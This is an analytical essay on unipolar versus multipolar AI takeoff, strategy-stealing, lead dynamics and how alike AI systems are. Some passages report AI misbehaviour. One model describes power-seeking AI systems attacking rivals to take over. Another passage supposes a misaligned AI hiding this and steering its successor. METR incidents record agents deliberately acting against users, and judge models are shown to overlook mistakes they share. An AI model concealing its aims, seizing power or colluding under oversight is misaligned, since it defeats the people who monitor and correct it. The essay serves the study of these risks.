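# Unipolar and multipolar AI takeoff, and why strategy-stealing matters even when one project dominates

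## Two distinctions and one argument from game theory

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Forecasts differ on whether one company or state will pull far ahead or several will stay level, and on whether the AI systems in use will be much alike. For the case with several leaders, researchers often use an idea from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The idea is that humans can match any strategy of an AI that does not share their aims, and so gain influence over the future in proportion to the resources they hold.

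The strategy-stealing assumption is about matching rivals, but it still matters once a single project dominates, because competition continues inside the project. The owner's goals, the behaviours that training might produce and the people who want computing power all compete for some *key resource*, the one thing whose control largely decides which of them prevails. If some goals are easier to pursue than others, they can crowd out the rest even when the project has no rivals.

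### How many lead, and how alike the systems are

A takeoff is *unipolar* if one project or actor holds far more AI capability than all others, and *multipolar* if several hold comparable amounts. The leader in a unipolar takeoff is the *dominant project*. Some cases fall in between, such as one project with half of the world's capability and five with a tenth each, but the argument doesn't depend on where the line falls. Some writers count AI systems instead of projects, and ask whether one system or many will end up in control. The two counts can differ, since one company can run a thousand different systems. The terms here refer to projects, except where the AI systems have themselves become independent actors.

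Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a separate axis called homogeneity, which is how similar the AI systems in use are to each other. It runs from a *homogeneous* takeoff, with a single AI or many copies of one, to a *heterogeneous* takeoff, with many AIs that were trained very differently. Rohin Shah, another researcher, objected that this combines several variables. For example, two firms might start from the same algorithm and then fine-tune it (train it further for particular tasks) on quite different data, one for legal work and one for designing chips. Their systems would be homogeneous in algorithm but heterogeneous in fine-tuning data. Shah advised always saying in which respect the systems are alike. This is good advice because the respect that matters most in this debate is alignment, and Hubinger and Shah disagree about how much different fine-tuning would change it.

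Alignment has several meanings. The one that matters here is what Christiano, in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, called *intent alignment*: the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition concerns motive, not competence. Christiano has illustrated it with an assistant who buys apples because they believe the boss likes them, when the boss prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned but mistaken, and better information would make them more useful without making them more aligned. Christiano grants that the definition is imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and almost as unclear what a person "wants". Still, it is precise enough to show that an AI can be intent-aligned with its user on everything the user wants and yet be much better at some of those things than at others.

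Combining the two axes gives four cases. Hubinger described the multipolar homogeneous case and the unipolar heterogeneous case, and the table adds some detail to both. The other two cases are simple illustrations.

| | Homogeneous | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | One company trains a model far ahead of anyone else's and runs a million copies of it, in its laboratories, its legal department and its sales office. The copies are alike in algorithm, training and alignment. | One organisation produces many different AI systems: a chip designer, a negotiator and a drug-discovery system, for example, each with its own training data and its own objective. |
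| Multipolar | Many organisations use AI, and development is slow and continuous, but the systems are basically the same in structure and alignment, perhaps because everyone licenses or copies one successful design. | Several states and companies of similar strength train systems by methods of their own. Some of the systems are aligned with their operators and some are not. |

People tend to miss the unipolar heterogeneous cell. Shah asked Hubinger what such a takeoff could be, since he had assumed that similarity between systems matters only when there are several actors. Hubinger replied with the case in the table, which already has a good deal of variety, and so possible competition, within a single project.

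Neither axis determines how fast the takeoff goes in calendar time, or whether it is continuous, meaning that ability keeps to its earlier trend rather than leaping ahead of it. Hubinger's multipolar case is slow and continuous. Andrew Critch, who also works on AI risk, has described a fast one, in which several AI systems become superintelligent within months of a breakthrough. Capabilities spread between them quickly enough that none gets far ahead of the others, and they end up dividing the Earth among themselves.

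A unipolar takeoff need not involve a jump either. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* tabulates what several well-known writers expect. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects both a discontinuity and a single project massively ahead, while Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson expect neither. The entry for the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo combines a single project far ahead with no discontinuity. A comment below the table expresses doubt about that combination, because a project strong enough to overrule all its rivals could probably produce a discontinuity soon afterwards anyway. That may be right, but the combination seems odd partly because of how the page defines a discontinuity. Its definition requires one project to suddenly have much more advanced AI than the rest of the world combined, so it includes polarity. If a discontinuity is just a break in the trend,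 a project could get far ahead without one by turning a small lead into a large one through steady growth.

### How to steal a strategy

The phrase "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof John Nash devised in the 1940s for the board game Hex. The proof is easiest to follow with gomoku. Black and White take turns placing a stone on a board of 15 by 15 points, starting with Black, and the first to get five stones in an unbroken row wins. I will assume for now that a row of six or more also wins. The *strategy-stealing argument* shows that White, who moves second, cannot have a guaranteed win.

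1. Suppose that White does have a winning strategy. Call it S. It is a complete set of replies, one for every position that White can face, and it leads to a win whatever Black does.
2. Black opens by placing a stone anywhere at all, and from then on acts as if that stone were not there.
3. White places a stone. Leaving the ignored stone aside, Black now faces a board with one enemy stone on it. That is what White faces on the first turn of an ordinary game, so Black can follow S with the colours swapped.
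4. Black carries on in this way. If S puts the next stone where the ignored one already lies, Black has that point covered, so she plays on any empty point and ignores the new stone instead.
5. S produces a winning row for whoever follows it, and a spare stone of one's own does no harm. So Black wins.
6. By assumption White, who also follows S, wins too. They cannot both win the same game, so there is no such strategy as S.

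What strategy-stealing proves depends on the game. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) applies Zermelo's theorem to Hex. The theorem says that any finite two-player game without chance or hidden information is, under perfect play, a win for the first player, a win for the second player or a draw. Strategy-stealing rules out a win for the second player, and Hex cannot end in a draw, so the first player must be able to win. Gomoku can end in a draw, so the argument shows only that Black, who moves first, can avoid losing. The argument also applies to noughts and crosses, which is a draw under perfect play. Victor Allis proved by a complete computer search that the first player wins Gomoku, according to *Go-moku family of games*, a guide from the International Computer Games Association.

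Four conditions do the work, on top of the open board and the absence of chance.

- There are two players. The contradiction in step 6 is that both of them win. With three or more, two can gang up on the third, and perhaps nobody has a guaranteed win for anyone to steal. To learn that a particular player lacks one is then to learn very little about who will come out on top.
- They take turns. Black can borrow White's strategy only because there is a second player's position for Black to step into. If both move at once there is no such position.
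- The game is symmetric. Whatever one player can do, the other can do with the same results. Go as people now play it fails this test, because White gets compensation points for moving second. Black can pass on the first turn and so become the second player in all but name, but the points stay with White.
- An extra move never hurts. Chess fails here, because there are positions in which a player would rather pass and has to make a damaging move. So, surprisingly, does standard gomoku. In the rules that ICGA lists, a row longer than five does not win, so Black's ignored stone might turn a winning five into a worthless six.

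A game can be symmetric even if the players have different goals. In Hex, Red tries to connect the top of the board to the bottom and Blue tries to connect left to right. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) gives a definition of symmetry that covers such games. Two players take turns claiming elements of a finite set U. The first player wins by completing any set in a family W₁, the second by completing any set in a family W₂, and the game is a draw if the elements run out before either does so. The game is symmetric if some permutation π of U (a relabelling of its elements) turns the sets in W₁ into exactly the sets in W₂. In Hex, π is a reflection of the board that swaps one pair of sides for the other. Symmetry therefore requires that everything that would satisfy one player has a counterpart, exactly as hard to get, that would satisfy the other. Applying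 the strategy-stealing argument to conflicts between AI systems, or between human values, requires checking whether this condition holds there.

### A strategy that exists and that nobody has found

The argument shows that White has no forced win, but not where Black should put the next stone. It supposes that White has a winning strategy S, and the last step proves that S doesn't exist, so Black ends up with no strategy to steal. In a sufficiently large and complicated variant of gomoku, a strong human playing second would still consistently beat a weak one playing first.

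Bodwin and Grossman illustrate the point with a construction. They start with any two-player game X that cannot end in a draw, and define a new game in which the first player begins by choosing which side of X to play. The first player can always win the new game, because one side of X has a winning strategy. But to choose correctly she has to know which side that is, which was already the whole difficulty of X.

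The difficulty also arises in less contrived games. The paper's main result is that finding an optimal first move in symmetric games of the Hex type is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some power of the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for problems this hard.

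The proof starts from an older result, that it is equally hard to tell who wins from a partly filled Hex board. Bodwin and Grossman take such a board, with Red to move, make two copies of it, and add two new elements, r and b. A player wins by holding r together with a complete red path on either copy, or b together with complete blue paths on both copies, or r and b together. The winning sets are the same for both players, so the game is symmetric, and they show that it cannot end in a draw. By strategy-stealing, then, the first player has a winning opening. If she takes one of r and b, her opponent must take the other at once, so claiming either amounts to choosing a colour. It turns out that b is a winning opening exactly when Blue wins the original position. Anyone with a quick way of finding the winning opening would therefore also have a quick way of solving the Hex position. (With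 one copy the construction fails. In some positions whoever moves next wins, and there the first player could open with either r or b, so her choice would reveal nothing.)

The result concerns the class of games as a whole, and particular games can be easy. In one of the paper's examples, players claim lines between dots, and the first to own every line within some group of k dots wins. All the opening moves are equivalent, so any of them is optimal. But for games in general, proving that one side could match the other doesn't help that side find the moves to do it.

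### What the players compete for

Unlike a two-player board game, the real world has many parties acting at once, none of whom can see the whole situation, and no final move after which the score is counted. Christiano takes from the proof the idea that symmetry protects a player. To apply it, he needs something that parties with very different aims would all find useful. He calls this *flexible influence*, meaning power over the future that its holder can decide later how to use. Money is the clearest example, and computing power and political control are others. A finished cathedral doesn't qualify, because whoever paid for it has already chosen how to use their resources.

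In the discussion under his post, Christiano explained the idea through instructions a person might give an AI. "Start a car company" is too narrow. An instruction to make money and ensure that the user keeps control of the company and its profits is closer to what he means, and "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" is closer still. An AI that wants to fill the galaxy with factories and a group of humans who want a just society have final goals with little in common, but for a long time they want many of the same things as means to those goals. To that extent, a good move for one is a good move for the other, so their situation is roughly symmetric, like the board game.

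It is only a rough one, since holding influence and getting what one values are different things. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked Christiano whether the assumption is only that humans can capture a similar amount of flexible influence, or also that this influence will lead to a good outcome. Dai thought that people, himself included, switched back and forth between the two. Hubinger's later version, which concerns a single AI system, addresses this difference. A person might control half the money in the world and own an AI that is far better at using it to make more money than to create a society worth living in.

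## How one project could come to dominate

Most writers on AI takeoff worry about one project gaining a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that the project could overrule every rival. This requires more than a lead in capability, since a project can have far more capable AI than its rivals and still be unable to make them do anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reader's guide to one of the book's chapters, gives his definition as advantages, technological or otherwise, "sufficient for complete world domination".

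Whoever holds the advantage need not use it, and it can be hard to tell whether anyone has it. In the discussion under Grace's guide, Joshua Fox suggested the United States in 1945 as an example. It alone had atom bombs, and it might have dominated the world by dropping them on Soviet cities. Another commenter doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The commenter thought that losing a few more cities might only have provoked the Soviet Union into overrunning the rest of Europe.

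Someone who fully used a decisive strategic advantage would create a *singleton*, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can block any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls such things as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. A singleton "need not be monolithic", he adds, and like a liberal state it could contain many independent agents with their own goals, who could still compete with each other below the highest level.

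### From months to multiples

Suppose that two projects follow the same path of progress, one of them L months behind the other, and that capability doubles every d months. At time t the leader's capability is C₀ · 2^(t/d), where C₀ is its starting level. The follower is where the leader was L months ago, at C₀ · 2^((t − L)/d). Dividing one by the other gives

leader ÷ follower = 2^(L/d).

The exponent L/d is the number of times capability doubles during the lead, so a lead of the same length gives a larger advantage when capability doubles faster. If the lead is four months and capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 2⁴ = 16 times as capable.

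Under steady exponential growth, the ratio doesn't depend on the date t, so it never changes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes this point about economies. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same rate, American output will still be eight times as large in a hundred years.

Accelerating growth is different, because d keeps shrinking. Forethought, a research organisation, uses a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate rises in proportion to size. Such a curve has the form 1/(k(T − t)), where k is a constant and T is the date at which the curve goes vertical. A follower L months behind has the same curve with T + L in place of T, so the ratio is 1 + L/(T − t). For a four-month lead it is 1.33 a year before T, 2 at four months before, 5 at one month before and 41 at three days before. Nothing real goes vertical,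 and Forethought expects the leader to reach the limits of technology and the others then to catch up. But the leader could do a great deal in the meantime. (Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.)

The formula leaves out how much computing power a project has to run its AI on. If, as a crude approximation, total research effort is the quality of the AI multiplied by the compute available to run it, a project with a quarter of the world's AI compute needs AI three times as good as everyone else's to match the rest of the world combined. That is about 1.6 doublings, or a lead of about six months if capability doubles every four months and about seven weeks if it doubles every month. A project with half the compute needs hardly any lead. Capability is also different from power, since a project whose AI becomes twice as good at writing software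 doesn't then own twice as many factories.

The formula also treats L as fixed. In practice the leader tries to lengthen it and the followers try to shorten it.

### What lengthens a lead and what shortens it

AI that does AI research is the best-known way to lengthen a lead. If a laboratory's AI improves its successor, and that successor improves the next, the leader's doubling time falls before anyone else's. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a simulation study by Tobias Sytsma, finds that this feedback loop makes competitors diverge without limit. It finds that two other, more ordinary loops can do the same, and calls them the development flywheel and the hardware moat. In the first, wide use of a model yields data that improve it. In the second, a leader spends its AI income on compute that rivals then lack.

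RAND's simulation produces two kinds of outcome across a wide range of assumptions. Either the spread of technology and slow investment erode the lead, or feedbacks pass a threshold and even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance. Followers' efforts are much more effective while the gap is still small. Such a simulation can show which conditions lead to each outcome, but not which conditions hold in the real world.

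Copying makes it harder for one project to dominate. Forethought points out that a graph of performance against computing time in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model. When a developer sells access to its AI, rivals can also train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. Spies and hackers can steal what developers don't sell, and staff who change employers take their knowledge with them.

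A project that withholds its model prevents competitors from distilling it, but earns no revenue from it. Secrecy and reinvested revenue both lengthen a lead, so the project has to trade one off against the other. Grace's example is the invention of writing. Its inventor might have seen it as the key to ever faster self-improvement, but hoarding it to seize power alone would probably have been a mistake. This argument may weaken later, if AI systems come to do nearly all the research. Very few people would then know the secrets, and stopping leaks from a data centre may be easier than stopping them from an industry.

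Regulation can help or hurt a leading project. The leader may lobby for rules that keep newcomers out, but a government may also break it up or take it over. The Spectator reports that American officials, worried about national security, made Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5. An order like this slows the spread of technology abroad and so may lengthen the country's lead, but the company loses customers.

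If a project with a four-month lead pauses for two months while its rival carries on, its lead shrinks to two months. With a doubling time of one month, its advantage falls from 16 times to 4 times. If both pause for the same two months, the ratio doesn't change.

### One project against everyone else

Bostrom's case for a single winner depends on short doubling times. In Grace's summary, leading projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If takeoff accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Bostrom also thinks the winner might be quite small, if most of the necessary insights are already public and a small team only has to add the last ones. Governments would want to watch such a team, but they might not notice it.

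Robin Hanson doubts that one small project could speed up so much while the rest of the world didn't. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a "local" explosion, in which a small team with tiny resources on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI architecture and races ahead. Hanson objects that intelligence is only a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which depends on many well-made parts. There is no one place to improve it, so the team would have to beat everyone else at thousands of separate improvements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites research finding that most innovation comes in many small steps, with an occasional larger one, and citation counts that show no academic field in which progress comes in big lumps.

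In the same conversation, Hanson said human-level AI was at least a century away. That looks very late now, but the argument doesn't depend on the date. A more serious problem is that the argument is about small teams with a single clever idea. It is weaker when applied to a project that already does a large part of the world's AI research.

In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, he added, it would have only a modest fraction of total output. A 10,000-fold increase is 13.3 doublings, so if productivity rises in step with capability, the team needs a lead of almost four and a half years at a doubling time of four months, or thirteen months at a doubling time of one month. A project with a hundred billion dollars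 needs only a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings, which means a lead of a little over two years at the slower rate and under seven months at the faster.

A commenter objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can steal from it, or if it controls a well-chosen part of the economy, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force. But he allowed that what counts as valuable could change abruptly. If AI research suddenly came to matter more than everything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent.

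Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He argued that there was still at least a 30 percent chance that one project would be able to take over. He thinks that several times in the last three centuries the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. In naval warfare, a single ship of a new type could sometimes have beaten all the ships of the old type combined. At ten to a hundred times the speed, a thirty-year lead would shrink to between about four months and three years.

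A project can get that far ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets leads even if the others together discover far more. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets leak more easily from a whole economy than from a laboratory.

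Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* later corrected a mistake in this argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If only a tenth of the leading car's acceleration comes from its engine, and the rest comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows slightly while the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. A project that gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research is in the same position. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

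If general progress becomes ten times faster, d falls to a tenth, but L also falls to nearly a tenth, so L/d hardly changes. The leader in the earlier example gets its sixteenfold advantage only if its lead stays at four months while everything else speeds up. For that to happen, it has to produce much of the progress itself and keep it secret. Kokotajlo guesses that it would probably be enough for one corporation to be doing 30 percent of all strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also thinks a corporation could take over a government by lobbying and trickery instead of defeating it in a war.

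### Lag, attack and defence

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein leave productivity aside and ask who can strike first. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count AI systems instead of projects. They assume that the systems seek power, and that the first one will attack every potential rival as soon as it can. Four lengths of time matter: the takeoff time TT, which they take to be the same for both systems; the lag LT between the start of the leader's takeoff and the follower's; the time AT that the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack; and the time DT that the follower needs to mount a defence. The leader strikes at TT + AT. The follower is ready at LT + TT + DT. The outcome is unipolar if

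AT < LT + DT.

Either a lag or a defence time longer than the attack time is enough for one project to dominate. In one example, someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days gets a probability of at least 92 percent for a unipolar outcome. In another, the attack takes 30 units of time on average, the lag is 15 and the defence takes 3, which gives a probability of about 0.3 percent.

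Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that it has no effect on polarity. This seems to contradict Bostrom, who holds that a faster takeoff means a wider gap. But takeoff speed still matters through the attack time (AT), because more advanced systems can prepare attacks and defences sooner, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge. If faster progress cuts AT from months to days and the lag stays at two months, the leader wins.

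One argument that a single project could dominate is that attack will probably be quicker than defence, at least at first. In cybersecurity, for example, if attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if both happen to find the same one. With much larger resources, the defender can find and repair nearly all the flaws, and defence may then have the advantage. The weak point is the model's definition of an attack as anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence. Hanson and Christiano doubt that a system slightly ahead of the others would have such an attack available.

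Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar outcome. Suppose each new system has a one in ten chance of being aligned with human values. If a single system wins, there is a one in ten chance that it is on humanity's side. If many survive, about a tenth of them are, and people can also bargain as part of a coalition, as small states do. They concede that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AI systems, and that a single winner is safer if such wars are likely enough. The argument also depends on the systems' chances of alignment being largely independent, which they would not be if the systems were close copies of one another.

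### A country that outgrows the rest

States start with far more resources than companies. Forethought asks whether the country that leads in AI could get a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until it produces more than 99 percent of the world's output. If growth accelerates, the largest economy should pull away from the others, as the hyperbolic curve showed.

This simple version fails if other countries can trade with each other. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. The leader, alone or with its allies, must therefore start with more than half of world output. Forethought finds this plausible for the United States. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. (A quarter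 share cannot itself rise eightfold, but the figure is roughly right if the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

No country can make everything it needs. Chips, for example, depend on firms in many countries, and a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. Forethought replies that this would leave each country's share of world output unchanged, and that a country whose economy doubles every year or faster might accept a brief loss in exchange for permanent dominance. The country might also stop trading gradually, or use the threat of stopping to negotiate better terms.

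Forethought worries most about the objection that technology would spread to other countries. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American firms would earn the most by using their AI to show, for example, German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots would then be in Germany. American firms would compete to sell this service. Only a determined government could stop them, and doing so would make its own country poorer in the short run. Forethought thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might make the same effort.

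If 51 of 100 people with equal shares can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may refuse to join the first 51. But a shared ideology might hold the group together, and a national government can stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

A leader that stops growing faster than the rest will eventually lose its lead, unless it has taken something the others can't copy. Resources in space could be that thing, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources would make its temporary lead permanent. It is much less clear that a country with 60 percent of world output could claim nearly everything, since the others would anticipate the attempt.

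A single company would find it harder to overtake the rest of the world. Forethought imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion worth of robots and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the world in nine months, the company's capital would have to double every month (2⁹ = 512). Forethought expects capital to double about once a year soon after AI can do all human work, so it calls this outcome plausible but unlikely. It has since become somewhat less doubtful, because AI might first improve itself a great deal through software alone.

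### The race so far

By 2026, leads in AI capability had become shorter. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

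That median is for models, and a company can lead for longer by replacing its own model, as OpenAI did with o1-mini and o1 in Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models. The best models have also been very close together, so some changes of lead may be noise. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks. The 90 percent confidence interval is almost three points wide for o1 and about five for o1-mini.

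Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up once in this period, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. A single change to a faster but steady pace raises the ratio between leader and follower once, and the ratio then stays constant. The trend has been straight since April 2024, with no sign of the continuing acceleration that would make the ratio keep growing. But an index point is not a fixed multiple of capability, so the trend can't be used to calculate the doubling time that the formula needs. The index also wouldn't capture the progress of a company that had stopped releasing its best models, which Kokotajlo expects the leaders to do early in a takeoff.

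How much of an advantage a seven-week lead gives also depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable as a follower seven weeks behind. If it doubles every month, the factor is about 3, which is what a project with a quarter of the world's compute needed to match everyone else in the earlier example. If it doubles every week, the factor is 128. So a race as close as this one could still end with a single project far ahead, if its rivals couldn't copy it any faster than they do now.

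## How alike the AI systems would be

The leading AI companies use similar methods, and many of their customers adapt an existing model rather than train their own. In 2020 Hubinger argued that a takeoff would probably be homogeneous, partly for reasons like these. He was thinking mainly of alignment, and expected the AI systems in use to be all aligned or all misaligned, to about the same degree.

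### Five reasons to expect similar systems

Training an advanced AI system costs far more than running it. Hubinger infers that a developer who can afford to train one can also run many copies, and will offer new services by fine-tuning its existing model. The market of 2025 and 2026 largely fits this. In July 2026, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) taking security tests, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), though they weren't all copies of one model.

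The cost of training also gives other organisations a reason to buy or license the first advanced system instead of building a competitor. So far this has produced several families of related models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each train their own, and smaller developers often start from a model that a larger one has published. Some models may be related without this being public. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared a model from Google with one from the company Writer. On the roughly 3,000 test questions that both models got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the models.

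Some organisations will build their own system anyway, such as a state that doesn't want its security to depend on another state's AI. Hubinger expects them to copy whatever has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. DeepSeek's use of American training methods is an example. One commenter compared AI to fighter aircraft. People can build flying machines in many ways, but nearly all First World War fighters were cloth-covered biplanes, and nearly all Second World War fighters were metal monoplanes. Others replied that vehicles as a whole are very diverse, and that the Manhattan Project developed two bomb designs at once because nobody knew which would work better. In the current race, rivals copy each other's methods but still train their own *weights*, the numbers inside a model that determine how it behaves.

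Developers will also use their first advanced system to help build the next. If that system is aligned and good at alignment research, Hubinger expects its successor to be aligned too. If it is misaligned and hides this, it may steer its successor toward the same aims. Developers already train models on other models' outputs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) notes the growing use of a method in which a student model writes text and a teacher model supplies probabilities for each next word.

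Hubinger's remaining reason concerns reckless developers. He expects that small groups that take more risks will eventually be able to build something equivalent to the first advanced system, but that the best systems will by then be so far ahead that these latecomers won't threaten humanity's survival. This is harder to reconcile with a race in which the lead lasts about seven weeks, but the followers in that race are large companies, so his claim about small groups could still be right. Misbehaviour also isn't limited to latecomers' systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the models METR assessed came from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

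### Homogeneous in what?

Shah thinks that the first three of these reasons show only that systems will have similar algorithms. Hubinger then assumes, without saying so, that similar algorithms lead to similar alignment. The argument about successors shows at most that alignment will stay similar once it is similar. Shah expects alignment to depend a good deal on fine-tuning, which will differ greatly from one use to another. Like Hubinger, he expects most systems to end up similarly aligned, but because people will try to align all of them.

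Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only to a limited extent. If a model is already general enough to draft contracts and design chips, fine-tuning it on contracts mostly selects which of its abilities it uses, which he calls locating the task. He doesn't expect that fine-tuning to change whether the model is trying to do what people ask of it or has some other aim. Models fine-tuned for different uses can therefore have the same alignment.

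Shah asked whether this was true of GPT-3, the best-known language model at the time. Hubinger answered, with some uncertainty, that it would apply to systems that had become fairly coherent *mesa-optimizers*. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it for. If models don't become mesa-optimizers of this kind, there may be no fixed aim for fine-tuning to preserve. Another commenter expected the learning algorithms to be similar but the trained models to differ, because fine-tuning might turn a system into a more or less different one.

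### Models that make the same mistakes

Nobody has a good measure of how alike two models are in alignment. Researchers can more easily measure whether models make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are more informative than overall agreement, since any two accurate models will agree on the many questions both get right.

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford University's Helm, has the answers of 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 42 percent on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give about 13 percent, and 60 percent on Helm, where it would give 33 percent.

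Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two strangers would tend to choose the same ones. Errors in the answer key could account for part of the rise in shared mistakes as models become more accurate. If the key is wrong and two good models both give the right answer, the method counts this as a shared mistake.

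Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, the same as if there were only five or six firms choosing independently. Some of this agreement may be justified, since the models could all be right that a particular applicant is a poor fit.

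Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is the same chance for two models that are equally accurate but err independently. Suppose each model gives the right option an average probability of 0.7, and every question has four options. Independent models would agree on the right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and on a wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.03, so expected agreement is 0.52. If observed agreement is 0.64, then κ = (0.64 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A κ of zero means the models agree no more often than equally accurate, independent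 models would.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the usual kinds of fine-tuning don't seem to undo the similarity.

Shared mistakes matter when one model checks another. In a second experiment, nine models judged free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model, accepted 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67 percent of a more accurate Llama model's. A project that uses copies of one system to check each other should therefore expect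 them to miss the mistakes they have in common.

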